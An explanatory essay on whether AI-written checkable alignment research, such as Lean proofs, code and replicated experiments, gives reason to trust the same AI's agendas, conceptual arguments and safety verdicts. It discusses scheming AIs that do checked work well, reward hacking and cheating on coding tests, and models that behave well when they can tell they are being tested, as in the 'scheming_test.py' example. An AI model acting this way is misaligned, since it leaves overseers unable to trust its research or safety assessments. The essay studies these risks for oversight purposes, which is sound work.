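# Checkable and judgment-laden alignment research as evidence about an AI author

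## What is the question, and where did it come from?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Alignment research includes finding out whether a given system does pursue those aims. Until recently, people did nearly all of this research. AI systems now do a growing share, and some of their work is far easier to check than the rest.

Suppose an AI system gives its developers two documents. One is a proof that a piece of monitoring software will flag every message of a certain form. The proof is written in a formal language, so the developers can run a proof checker, a program that tests each step against the rules of logic. If every step passes, the proof is valid, regardless of how the AI arrived at it or what the AI was trying to achieve. The developers still have to check that the theorem describes the software they run, but that takes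 only a modest amount of reading. The other document is a memo concluding that the company's next AI system is safe to deploy.

The developers can check much of the memo too, by looking up the experiments behind it, repeating a few and redoing the arithmetic. But they cannot run a test of its conclusion, which depends on whether these were the right experiments, whether the new system will behave in use as it did under test, and how much evidence ten reassuring results provide if all ten rely on one assumption. Deployment might eventually show whether the conclusion was right, but by then a wrong conclusion could have caused harm.

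The proof is a checkable output, one that people can show to be correct or incorrect by a proof check, a test, a measurement or a repeat of the experiment. The memo is a judgment-laden output, which people can assess only by thinking and arguing about it, because no test settles the matter in time. Suppose the same AI has produced several hundred proofs and programs over the past year, and nearly all of them passed their checks. How much reason does that record give us to believe the memo?

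An AI's checkable alignment research might be a poor guide to its judgment-laden research for innocent reasons. The AI may be better at proofs than at weighing evidence, as many people are. Its training may also have taught it reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure by exploiting the measure's flaws instead of doing the intended task. For example, a coding system might pass the tests on its program by exploiting flaws in them, without making the program work. A less innocent possibility is that the AI is scheming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses that word for an AI that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim. A schemer that could tell which of its outputs the developers check would have a strong reason to do those well.

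The question matters most at handoff, when people rely on AI systems' judgment about safety instead of checking it themselves. In his April 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes handoff as the stage where humans no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good.

### Leike's plan

The idea of having AI systems do alignment research, and then relying on that research, owes much to Jan Leike. In March 2022, while working on OpenAI's alignment team, he used his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, to propose a "minimal viable product" for alignment. The business term means the simplest version of a product that customers can already use. Leike meant an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems.

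He started from the view that humans may be unable to solve alignment completely without help, but may be able to build a useful research assistant. He also thought that evaluation is often easier than generation. He found it easier to tell whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one, and he asked what the best of a hundred, or a million, ideas from a future language model would look like. He believed the field had more good projects than people to carry them out, so an automated researcher would let organisations use computing power to make progress. The assistant would not need to be fully aligned, because it could work without access to the open internet and could withhold some of its knowledge as long as part of what it offered was helpful.

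This plan depends on people recognising good alignment research when they see it. Leike argued that if people cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one, even with AI help, then proposals from human researchers face the same problem. That is true, but it leaves out a difference that Carlsmith points to. A reviewer reading a colleague's paper usually has more than the paper to go on. She may have good evidence that the colleague is mostly trying to do honest work, and such evidence is harder to get about an AI. So the same text can deserve more trust from one author than from another. A commenter in the Alignment Forum thread on *A minimal viable product for alignment* raised the related worry that choosing strategies that look promising to a human reviewer rewards strategies for looking promising, and called this the main problem with outsourcing alignment research.

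OpenAI adopted the plan anyway in July 2023, when it announced a "Superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by first working out how to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level alignment researcher and then using it to solve the rest. Such a system, called an automated alignment researcher, is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human help.

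A year later, Leike (2024) described the difficulty as a yes-or-no question without an answer key: is this good alignment research? He was speaking in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk he gave after leaving OpenAI. Researchers usually got answers by trying something and seeing what happened, or by paying someone more expert to judge. He expected both methods to fail eventually, because at some point there is no better expert to hire, and nobody wants to settle some questions by trying, such as whether an AI agent's course of action harms a human. He still thought evaluation was easier than generation, for alignment research in particular, though it is fair to call that a bet.

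### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The terms the field now uses for this difference, "crisp" and "fuzzy", come from a post Leike published in November 2024. Bowkis and colleagues describe a crisp task as one with clear criteria, where people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of working out what a research paper implies.

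An AI can learn some fuzzy tasks from human judgment. Hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes a patch of a photograph a bus, but people spot buses easily, and an AI can learn from their answers. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for those where there are no clear criteria and human judgment is also systematically flawed. They argue that alignment research is full of these tasks, and that an AI could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong case for safety without scheming.

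Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote *Alignment is not solved* after the company released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. He reported that his team had not made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its research on supervising them had focused on the problem for a good part of that year. The team did not really know why. Its best guess was that extra reasoning did not help on the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable answers, so methods that work through reasoning had nothing to improve.

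He considered automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task but doubted that this blocked the plan. In several areas, researchers can measure progress by, for example, how much of a performance gap a strong model closes when a weaker one supervises it, or how often an auditing AI draws bad behaviour out of the model it examines. An automated researcher can work on improving those numbers. He added that his team spent only a very small fraction of its research time on decisions that rest on taste. He may well be right, but time spent is a poor measure of how much those decisions matter, because a team can choose its agenda (which research questions to pursue and how to divide effort among them) in an afternoon and then spend a year working on it.

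### Carlsmith's three domains

Carlsmith instead divides fields by how people evaluate work in them. In "number go up" domains, they look at a metric. His main example is the score for how well a language model predicts internet text. Research on making AI systems more capable has many such metrics, and alignment research has some, such as how often a model flatters its users or hacks its rewards.

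In what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, people ask whether an experiment was worth doing, how to read the results and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, but scientists have a good record of settling them, which he attributes to experiments that test the candidate answers and formal methods, such as mathematics, that catch many mistakes. Agreement is harder where experiments and formal methods help less. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and some disputes in theoretical physics depend on claims that make no testable predictions. He counts much of alignment research as normal science and is fairly hopeful about it.

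His remaining domain is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing until they come to a view. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate, and he thinks humans have a pretty weak record of evaluating such work. Some alignment research is also conceptual, such as overall strategies, accounts of how a future system might go wrong, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

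Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research depends on the tools available for evaluating the work, not on how much thinking went into it. He gives the example of Einstein's theory of relativity, which was a conceptual breakthrough but doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because it made predictions that astronomers and physicists could test. The classification can also change over time. When researchers first proposed having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, in 2018, people could do little except think about the idea. AI systems have since become capable enough for experiments on it. Carlsmith cares about whether a test is available before anyone has to rely on the answer. For a memo on a new system's safety, the most direct test is deploying the system, and by then people are already relying on the memo.

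An AI might therefore be very good at conceptual research while people remain badly placed to confirm it. Carlsmith found the leading systems of early 2025 decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and he leaves open whether conceptual work will be any harder to automate. He worries about how people will evaluate that work, and he proposes, in part, to automate the checkable research first and use it to make the rest easier to check.

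When work is hard to assess directly, people can also evaluate its author. Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation with the example of a string theory textbook. A reader who wants to know whether it is accurate can study the physics, or can look into the professors who wrote it and how they went about it. For AI systems, he describes process-focused evaluation as a problem of understanding how a system's behaviour generalises from domains where people check its output well to domains where they check it poorly. The developers with the proof and the memo face this problem, and they have less to go on than the textbook's reader, who can draw on long experience of how well a physicist's reputation predicts good work.

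### From proofs to safety verdicts

Some research outputs fall between proofs and safety memos, and experts agree somewhat about them. Anthropic researchers built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of research proposals, and the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced safety researchers preferred. Disputed pairs have no agreed answer to score against, so the designers looked for pairs on which people agreed. Even so, they estimate that human researchers match the benchmark's labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

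Leike's and Carlsmith's terms overlap enough that we can rank some typical outputs of an automated alignment researcher from most to least checkable. The ranking is approximate, especially in the middle.

| Output | How people can assess it | Crisp or fuzzy | Carlsmith's domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Run the proof checker, read the theorem | Crisp | Normal science, by formal methods |
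| Code for an experiment | Test it and run it | Crisp | Normal science |
| Lower rate of reward hacking on a fixed set of tasks | Repeat the measurement | Crisp | Number go up |
| Explanation of an experimental result | Test what else it predicts | Partly fuzzy | Normal science |
| Ranking of research proposals | Compare it with experts' preferences | Fuzzy | Between normal science and conceptual research |
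| Account of how a future AI system might deceive its developers | Think and argue | Fuzzy | Conceptual research |
| Safety verdict: an overall estimate of how likely a system is to be safe | Think and argue about the combined evidence | Fuzzy | Conceptual research, at least in part |

A single project can span several rows of this table. Bowkis and colleagues describe an AI agent that probes another system for bad behaviour. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to interpret a given transcript and how to present its findings, even though the job looks well defined.

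### How much research AI systems do

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike listed the work that Anthropic's model Claude took over during 2025. At the start of the year, people on the team still wrote most research code by hand, and by the end Claude wrote almost all of it. Claude also did most of the transcript reading, ran standard procedures mostly on its own, and audited other models for misbehaviour. Claude models from early 2025 onward passed the alignment team's interview for research brainstorming. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep these tools.

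Leike took all this as a sign that an automated alignment researcher was in sight. He expected it to come through a series of small improvements to existing models, which would let his team adjust its safeguards along the way. He was less sure that research taste could be automated. If taste did become a bottleneck, he thought, researchers could let the models try lots of things, filter the findings, and have the models replicate the most interesting results many times, though somebody would still have to judge which results were interesting.

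He also wrote that the automation of AI research, which includes alignment research, had begun. As automation spreads, AI capabilities might improve much faster, which might leave little time to work out how to align a superintelligent system.

Leike's account resembles an early stage of automation described by Bowkis and colleagues, in which AI agents carry out fairly open-ended tasks while people choose the research directions and assemble the safety verdict. In a later stage, the agents also propose research directions and increasingly assemble the safety verdicts, while the human researchers act roughly like a funding body reading the results of a grant.

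## What does checking a proof, a program or an experiment establish?

People check proofs, programs and experiments in different ways, and each check covers less of the work than people tend to think. The rest depends on the author's judgment. So when the author is an AI, work that people treat as settled still depends partly on the judgment in doubt.

### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians write proofs for each other and skip the steps that a trained reader can fill in. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step. Most of the cases below use Lean, a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. A person or an AI first writes the theorem as a formal statement. Whoever then writes the proof can use automated routines for the tedious parts. Lean turns the proof into one explicit derivation and passes it to the kernel, a small proof checker that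 rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

This rules out a lot. A proof that passes contains no forgotten cases, no slips of algebra and no step that merely looked obvious.

A pass only counts under certain conditions, though. Lean's "sorry" keyword lets an author leave a hole in a proof and fill it later, and authors can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean and AI agents to check the proofs in statistics papers. The system counts a result as fully verified only if the proof contains no reachable "sorry", uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and proves the same formal statement that reviewers approved before the proving began. Without that last condition, an AI that cannot prove a theorem may be able to prove a slightly different one, and Lean would accept it.

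### Whether the statement is the right one

The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, so somebody still has to decide whether that statement means what the mathematician meant. Small conventions can change the meaning. In Lean, 2 minus 3 equals 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, because natural numbers have no negatives. A theorem that looks right can therefore state something other than what was intended. Contradictory assumptions are worse, since any conclusion follows from them and the proof will pass.

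Careful people make these mistakes fairly often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers wrote Lean versions of 50 theorems from one of the field's leading journals and reviewed them by hand. They then ran several AI audits on each one and found mistakes in 11. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed in order to be true. The paper also reports that by October 2026 the maintainers of FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 fixes to statements that did not mean what they should, about one fix for every seven statements.

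Checking the statement is still much less work than checking the proof. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of review, gives the example of a project on Brownian motion whose main theorem depends on 227 formal items. A software tool picks out 14 of them, and a person has to read and understand those definitions and statements.

A valid formal proof also doesn't establish that the written argument it was based on is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a proof of this that wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and that product equals −1.) They then asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to write their argument as a Lean proof. The model worked out the correct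 factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because somebody has to resolve the ambiguities in the prose. That result covers every possible text, so it is little help in estimating how often a careful translation of a particular paper goes wrong. The counts from the *Annals* theorems are a better guide.

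### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI provided a large test of all this by publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service, and that many of the proofs come with Lean versions. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that OpenAI's notes to the collection put the share at about 42% of the main results.

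OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The number of withdrawals is small, but it reflects only the errors people had found so far. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the results without Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

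An expert checks that part by reading the proof. OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes correctness on such problems as "hard to establish without expert review".

An earlier study, Feldman and Karbasi's *Gödel Test* (2025), illustrates the difficulty the expert faces. They gave GPT-5 five of their own unpublished conjectures in combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best choice among a huge but finite number of options. They supplied one or two background papers for each problem, held back the conjecture itself, and checked the model's reasoning in detail. On the three easier problems its solutions were nearly correct, and on one of these it proved a different bound that refuted their conjecture. It failed on a problem that required combining results from two papers. On the hardest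 one it proposed the algorithm they had in mind but got the analysis wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite the study as a case of compelling but false proofs. A reader who knew the problems less well than Feldman and Karbasi could easily have missed the errors in the nearly correct solutions.

Models have become far stronger since GPT-5, and their errors harder to find. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a tool that uses leading AI models to referee papers. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal reviewers had missed these mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision, so in this sample the model's conclusions were more reliable than its arguments for them.

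The notes also describe an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked an early draft in twelve rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify, running on an older OpenAI model, then found an error that affected three places, and suggested fixes. People can confirm an error once a reviewer points it out, but they can't tell from twelve reviews that find nothing whether a proof is sound or contains a well-hidden mistake, particularly if the reviewers tend to miss the same things.

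### When the Lean version passes and the claim is still in doubt

The formal statement of a result can differ from the one in the paper. One of OpenAI's manuscripts concerns two-dimensional simplicial complexes, shapes glued together from points, edges and triangles, but its Lean version leaves out the requirement that the complex be two-dimensional. OpenAI disclosed this in its documentation, as *LeanReviewBench* points out, but a reader who saw only that a Lean proof existed would not know. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) catalogues OpenAI's result families and records whether the formal statements match the papers. The match is good for several of them. For one family, the first pass found only the symmetric case of the theorem in formal form. Another has Lean code for four of its nine manuscripts, and that code covers supporting lemmas.

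There is a subtler mismatch between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026 the company announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published Lean code with the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues compared the two. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of its input. The corresponding Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

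Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right, though they don't claim that it is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, co-author Anders Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem holds, but anyone who wants to build on the paper's lemmas still has to check them by hand.

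The dispute over another Millennium problem is about how much of the problem the theorem solves. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that a theory underlying particle physics has a sound mathematical basis, and presented this as part of the prize problem. A group of physicists later released the Lean code. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result is a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem excludes that form unless further techniques establish properties of the theory such as its mass gap, and he says OpenAI has not done this separately. Whether he is right depends on how to read the official description, which rerunning Lean cannot settle.

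Checking a result does not assess the choice of problem. OpenAI's model worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show where it is weak. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model itself had probably posed them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine on that point. If the mathematicians are right, a proof checker has verified answers to questions whose importance nobody has yet assessed.

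### Programs and their tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing a thousand tests shows that the program gave the right answer on those inputs, which is weaker than a proof, because the next input may be of a kind that nobody tried. For example, a sorting routine that drops repeated entries can pass every test if none of the test lists contained any.

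The tests used to check a program can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is an AI coding benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a bug report and writes a fix, which the benchmark then tests. It is called "Verified" because people had already screened its problems to remove unfair ones. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole benchmark. The rate among the rest is probably lower, since OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed.

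Those flaws make models look worse than they are. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which makes them look better than they are. A model that has memorized the fix for an old bug may be unable to fix a new one. Both errors can affect the same score, and rerunning the tests reveals neither.

Even good tests leave many of a maintainer's questions about a bug fix unanswered. The maintainer, who is responsible for the project's code, also wants to know whether the fix deals with the cause of the bug or only the reported symptom, whether the next programmer will understand it, and whether it breaks some use of the software that no test covers. Maintainers answer these questions by reading the code and arguing about it.

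Code for alignment experiments is also hard to check because nobody knows the right output in advance, and the experiment is run to find it. Researchers can test the parts, such as whether a script loads the right files, but many errors get past such tests. Suppose a script scores a model's honesty and counts a refusal to answer as an honest answer. The script may work exactly as designed and still produce a misleading score. If the same AI writes both the script and its tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. Apart from such innocent mistakes, models sometimes cheat on coding tests that they cannot pass honestly.

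### Experiments that replicate

The usual check on an experiment is to repeat it. In the simplest version, another team runs the original code on the original data. This catches invented numbers and copying errors. In a more demanding version, the team writes its own code and collects its own data, which also catches bugs and flukes. If the number comes out the same, it is probably a real and repeatable fact about the setup, but repeating the experiment doesn't establish what the number measures.

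The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a good example in the online discussion of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research. He wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals they release to signal to one another. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. As far as he could tell, the shorter figure came from measuring how long the chemical took to clear from the gap between cells and assuming that it cleared mainly through reabsorption. He thinks most of it drifts out of the gap instead.

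Wentworth then imagined a scientist who trusts only experiments. She repeats both measurements, and both hold up. She tries other methods, and most agree on 10 milliseconds, but the procedure that first gave 1 millisecond keeps giving it. She concludes that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. To find the real explanation, someone has to consider that one of the measurements is not measuring what the researchers believe. Wentworth expects the same of some empirical alignment research, though he does not know in advance which studies.

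Carlsmith agreed that ordinary science needs a lot of this kind of thinking, but he was concerned with whether people can test a claim once someone has made it. If an AI suggested that the chemical drifts away before the cells reabsorb it, people could plausibly design an experiment to test that. He seems right about this, which makes the example less discouraging than it first looks.

Wentworth answered that the suggestion has to come from somewhere. If people ask an AI whether a paper is missing an important idea and it names one, they can usually check it, but if it reports that the paper looks good, they have nothing to check. Carlsmith thought that, as long as the AI is not deliberately holding back, this is much like the problem of getting good suggestions from AI in any other field. He may be right. The twelve clean reviews of the Manin proof suggest that the problem also arises in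 other fields, including mathematics, where standards of correctness are unusually firm.

In neuroscience, two methods disagreed, which gave people a reason to investigate, but alignment researchers may have only one measurement. They also rarely get to observe whether a powerful system would do harm when it had the chance, which is what they care about, because nobody can safely give it the chance. So they use a measurable proxy, such as a benchmark for honesty.

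Bowkis and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a proxy goes wrong. An AI agent writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py". A model that can see the file name has a clue that it is being tested. If it behaves well, the researchers report a scheming rate of zero, and another team that runs the same file also gets zero. The result replicates, but both teams have measured how the model behaves when it can see from the file name that it is being tested for scheming. They doubt that a human researcher would choose such a name. They worry more about subtler clues, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from features that a human reviewer would never think to examine.

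Carlsmith's reply to Wentworth applies here as well. Once somebody suspects the file name, they can easily test it by renaming the file, running the experiment again and seeing whether the rate changes. But a result of zero gives people little reason to be suspicious.

### What rests on the author

Suppose an automated alignment researcher writes a paper on a new training method that lowers a model's rate of reward hacking from 20% to 5% on a fixed set of coding tasks. The researcher publishes its code, and an independent team repeats the experiment and gets 5%. By any ordinary standard, this work is checkable and has passed its check.

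The 5% depends on how the AI defined reward hacking and how it chose to detect it, perhaps with another model that reads transcripts. If the new method taught the model to hack in ways the detector misses, the measured rate would fall and the replication would show the same drop. Reviewers can look into this by reading transcripts themselves or building a second detector, but that takes work and involves new choices they would have to defend.

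The 20% depends on whether the AI put as much effort into tuning the old method as the new one, and whether it chose the tasks before or after seeing which ones improved. These are the easiest of the paper's judgments to check, provided the AI kept a full log of what it ran and the reviewers have time to read it. Reviewers have much less to work with if the paper reports only the final comparison.

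People will remember the paper's interpretation, something like "the method makes models more honest". The experiment covers one kind of cheating on one set of coding tasks, so a conclusion about honesty also needs an argument about how behaviour in one setting carries over to others. Further experiments can test parts of that argument, but a company deciding whether to use the method on its next system will not have run all of them.

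The AI also chose its research question. It could, for example, have studied whether models mislead their users in long conversations, where progress would be harder to measure. It may have picked reward hacking on coding tasks because that was the most important problem within reach, or because it offered a metric that would show improvement. Reviewers can form a view on this, but they cannot check the choice by replication, because nobody ran the project that the AI passed over.

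## Why are research agendas, conceptual arguments and safety verdicts hard to check?

A research agenda is hard to check mainly because the projects that an AI passed over do not appear in the work it hands to its developers. Conceptual arguments and safety verdicts are hard to check for somewhat different reasons, but a mistake in any of the three can stay hidden until people have acted on it.

### Research agendas

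Suppose an AI writes a year's research agenda for the company that built it, with a few pages of reasons. It proposes forty projects on how often models lie in short conversations, and none on whether AI agents that work alone for days conceal what they have done. The forty projects reduce the rate of lying, and outside teams replicate the results. The agenda's serious error is that it leaves out the work on agents, and checking the forty projects would not reveal this.

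The company might find out when one of its agents hides something that matters. With luck it finds out sooner, because another laboratory has studied agents or somebody asks about them in a meeting. Either way it has lost most of a year, and its systems have become more capable, so the neglected question may now be harder to study.

Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the important tasks that are hard to supervise. Someone has to judge whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the directions together are broad enough. An agenda also determines which metrics people will try to improve. At present, human researchers mostly invent the metrics and AI agents work on raising the scores. Once agents also propose the metrics, a flaw in one will affect every project that uses it.

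Wentworth's point about omissions applies here. An AI that reports nothing important missing from an agenda is making a claim about every question anyone might have asked, which leaves the developers nothing specific to check. Wentworth already has this problem with language models when he shows one a theory of his and it responds agreeably without mentioning the theory's basic conceptual confusion.

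Others in that discussion suggested that, instead of completeness, people could ask only that the AI raise the considerations it already understands well, or that it do not much worse than human researchers at raising the important ones. Wentworth was unimpressed by the idea that enough training would meet such a standard, and remarked that "hope" is a good word for plans that rely on an assumption nobody can verify. The comparison with human researchers still seems useful, because developers could test it on old agendas whose gaps have since become obvious. It can't cover gaps that human researchers and AI systems both overlook.

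### Conceptual arguments

A conceptual argument in alignment usually starts from general claims about AI systems and draws a conclusion about a system that does not exist yet. For example, one might argue that scheming requires long-term aims, that an AI trained only on short tasks will not form any, and that developers can therefore safely use such an AI for alignment research, even if it is very capable. Carlsmith has a more careful version, in which he thinks an AI might contribute to a long-term research project while aiming only at short-term targets, and that this is one way developers might avoid scheming.

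The simple version of the argument could be wrong in ways that a sympathetic reader would miss. Before it was trained on tasks, the model learned from human writing, much of it by people with long-term aims, and it might have picked some up. Or the argument might hold for each short task but fail for a system that strings thousands of them together. Researchers can look for long-term aims in today's models, but finding none would not settle the question, because the argument concerns a later and more capable model. If the argument is wrong, the developers may find out when that model acts on an aim they thought it could not have. They may also have left out the monitoring that would have caught this, because they believed the argument made it unnecessary.

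People have struggled to settle conceptual arguments about alignment, even among themselves. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could destroy humanity, on his disagreement with Paul Christiano, a more hopeful alignment researcher. Yudkowsky said that the effective altruism movement, which has funded much AI safety work, had spent ten years arguing over which of them to believe. Both were honest humans, and people still couldn't tell who was right. He expected people to do worse at judging arguments from an AI that might be lying.

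The example is some evidence, though the field was young and few people worked in it then. It also leads Carlsmith to worry about the common goal of building an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, because when experts disagree this much, someone first has to decide which of them are best.

### Safety verdicts

The safety verdict that Bowkis and colleagues discuss, which they call an overall safety assessment, estimates the chance that the next AI system is not scheming. They want that estimate to be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred of the systems an assessor gives a 1% chance of scheming should turn out to be scheming.

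Anyone can check a weather forecaster's calibration by comparing several hundred forecasts with the weather, but a company issues only a few safety verdicts a year, each about a different system, which is too few for the same check. The outcome of a single verdict is also weak evidence. If an AI puts the risk at 1% and the new system then behaves well for a year, that fits the estimate, but it would also happen most of the time if the true risk was 20%. A scheming system might also behave well for a year.

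Suppose an AI writes a verdict of 1% based on many clean test results, but the system under test could tell it was being tested. People discover the error after deployment, perhaps long after, when the system may already have done harm. The error can also affect later systems. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues analyse, each generation of AI helps to assess the next, so a wrongly approved system would help to write the verdict on its successor. They therefore want the verdict on any system that will do alignment research to also cover whether people will be able to assess that research well enough to judge the next generation.

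An AI can also wrongly conclude that a safe system is dangerous. The company then shelves the system, and probably nobody ever learns of the mistake.

An engineer who tests physical AI systems responded to the paper by arguing that part of the task is less fuzzy than it looks. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, and measure whether their tests have covered them and whether the machine behaved acceptably in each. They also have methods for finding situations the list left out. The engineer granted that this doesn't help combine correlated evidence or show whether a given test is relevant to alignment. It also works badly when a system behaves differently because someone is measuring it. Still, a verdict gives reviewers more to check when it comes with measurements of what the tests covered than when it comes with only a number.

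### Why people can't just try it and see

In most fields, people find their mistakes by trying things. In a 2026 note to his colleagues, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute explains why this often fails for alignment. The most direct test of a new drug is to give it to patients, but they may die if it does not work. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but shows less about what it does in people. Griffin thinks alignment and capabilities research both face this trade-off between direct and safe feedback, though perhaps not equally.

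A company that wants more capable AI can get fairly good feedback on its ideas. Whether a research idea is good is a fuzzy question, but the company can try the idea and see whether benchmark scores go up. Even a document about company culture is supposed to affect profits eventually. Bad ideas cost money and may bring lawsuits, but the company survives most of them and learns. Griffin claims only that the feedback itself does not do the damage, not that automating capabilities research is safe.

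A fully direct test of alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligent system, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training, which nobody can do. One safe alternative is to ask people whether a piece of research looks good, but Griffin doubts that it is wise to train an AI on their answers. He thinks much depends on whether researchers can find alignment tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback. If they can't, automated alignment research could fall behind even if the alignment problem is solvable.

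Researchers can train a small model to misbehave in a known way, creating what they call a model organism, and then test whether a new auditing method detects the misbehaviour. The feedback is safe, and it is direct for that small model, but somebody still has to judge whether the method would work on a much more capable system whose misbehaviour nobody planted.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it, although they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered from decades of poor judgment because people could keep testing. Repeated testing has worked less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. If a safety verdict is wrong, a company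 may deploy the system before anyone runs the experiment that would have exposed the mistake.

### How errors get past reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues warn of a convincing but badly wrong safety verdict. They assume that the AI is not scheming, though it may still misbehave in lesser ways, such as reward hacking. An AI that sabotaged the research would be a separate problem. So would a failure to find any alignment method, because the developers would then at least know they had failed.

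When a task is hard to supervise, an AI that learns from people's approval also learns to make the mistakes they approve of, and the same people are unlikely to notice those mistakes when they review its work later.

A single study can contain an error, for example when the AI misjudges how well a test of honesty measures honesty in general. A verdict can also be wrong even if every study behind it is sound, because each study leaves some uncertainty and whoever combines them may misjudge how likely they are to be wrong together.

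Human researchers make both kinds of error, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI-made errors to be harder to spot. Some of these reasons have stronger evidence than others.

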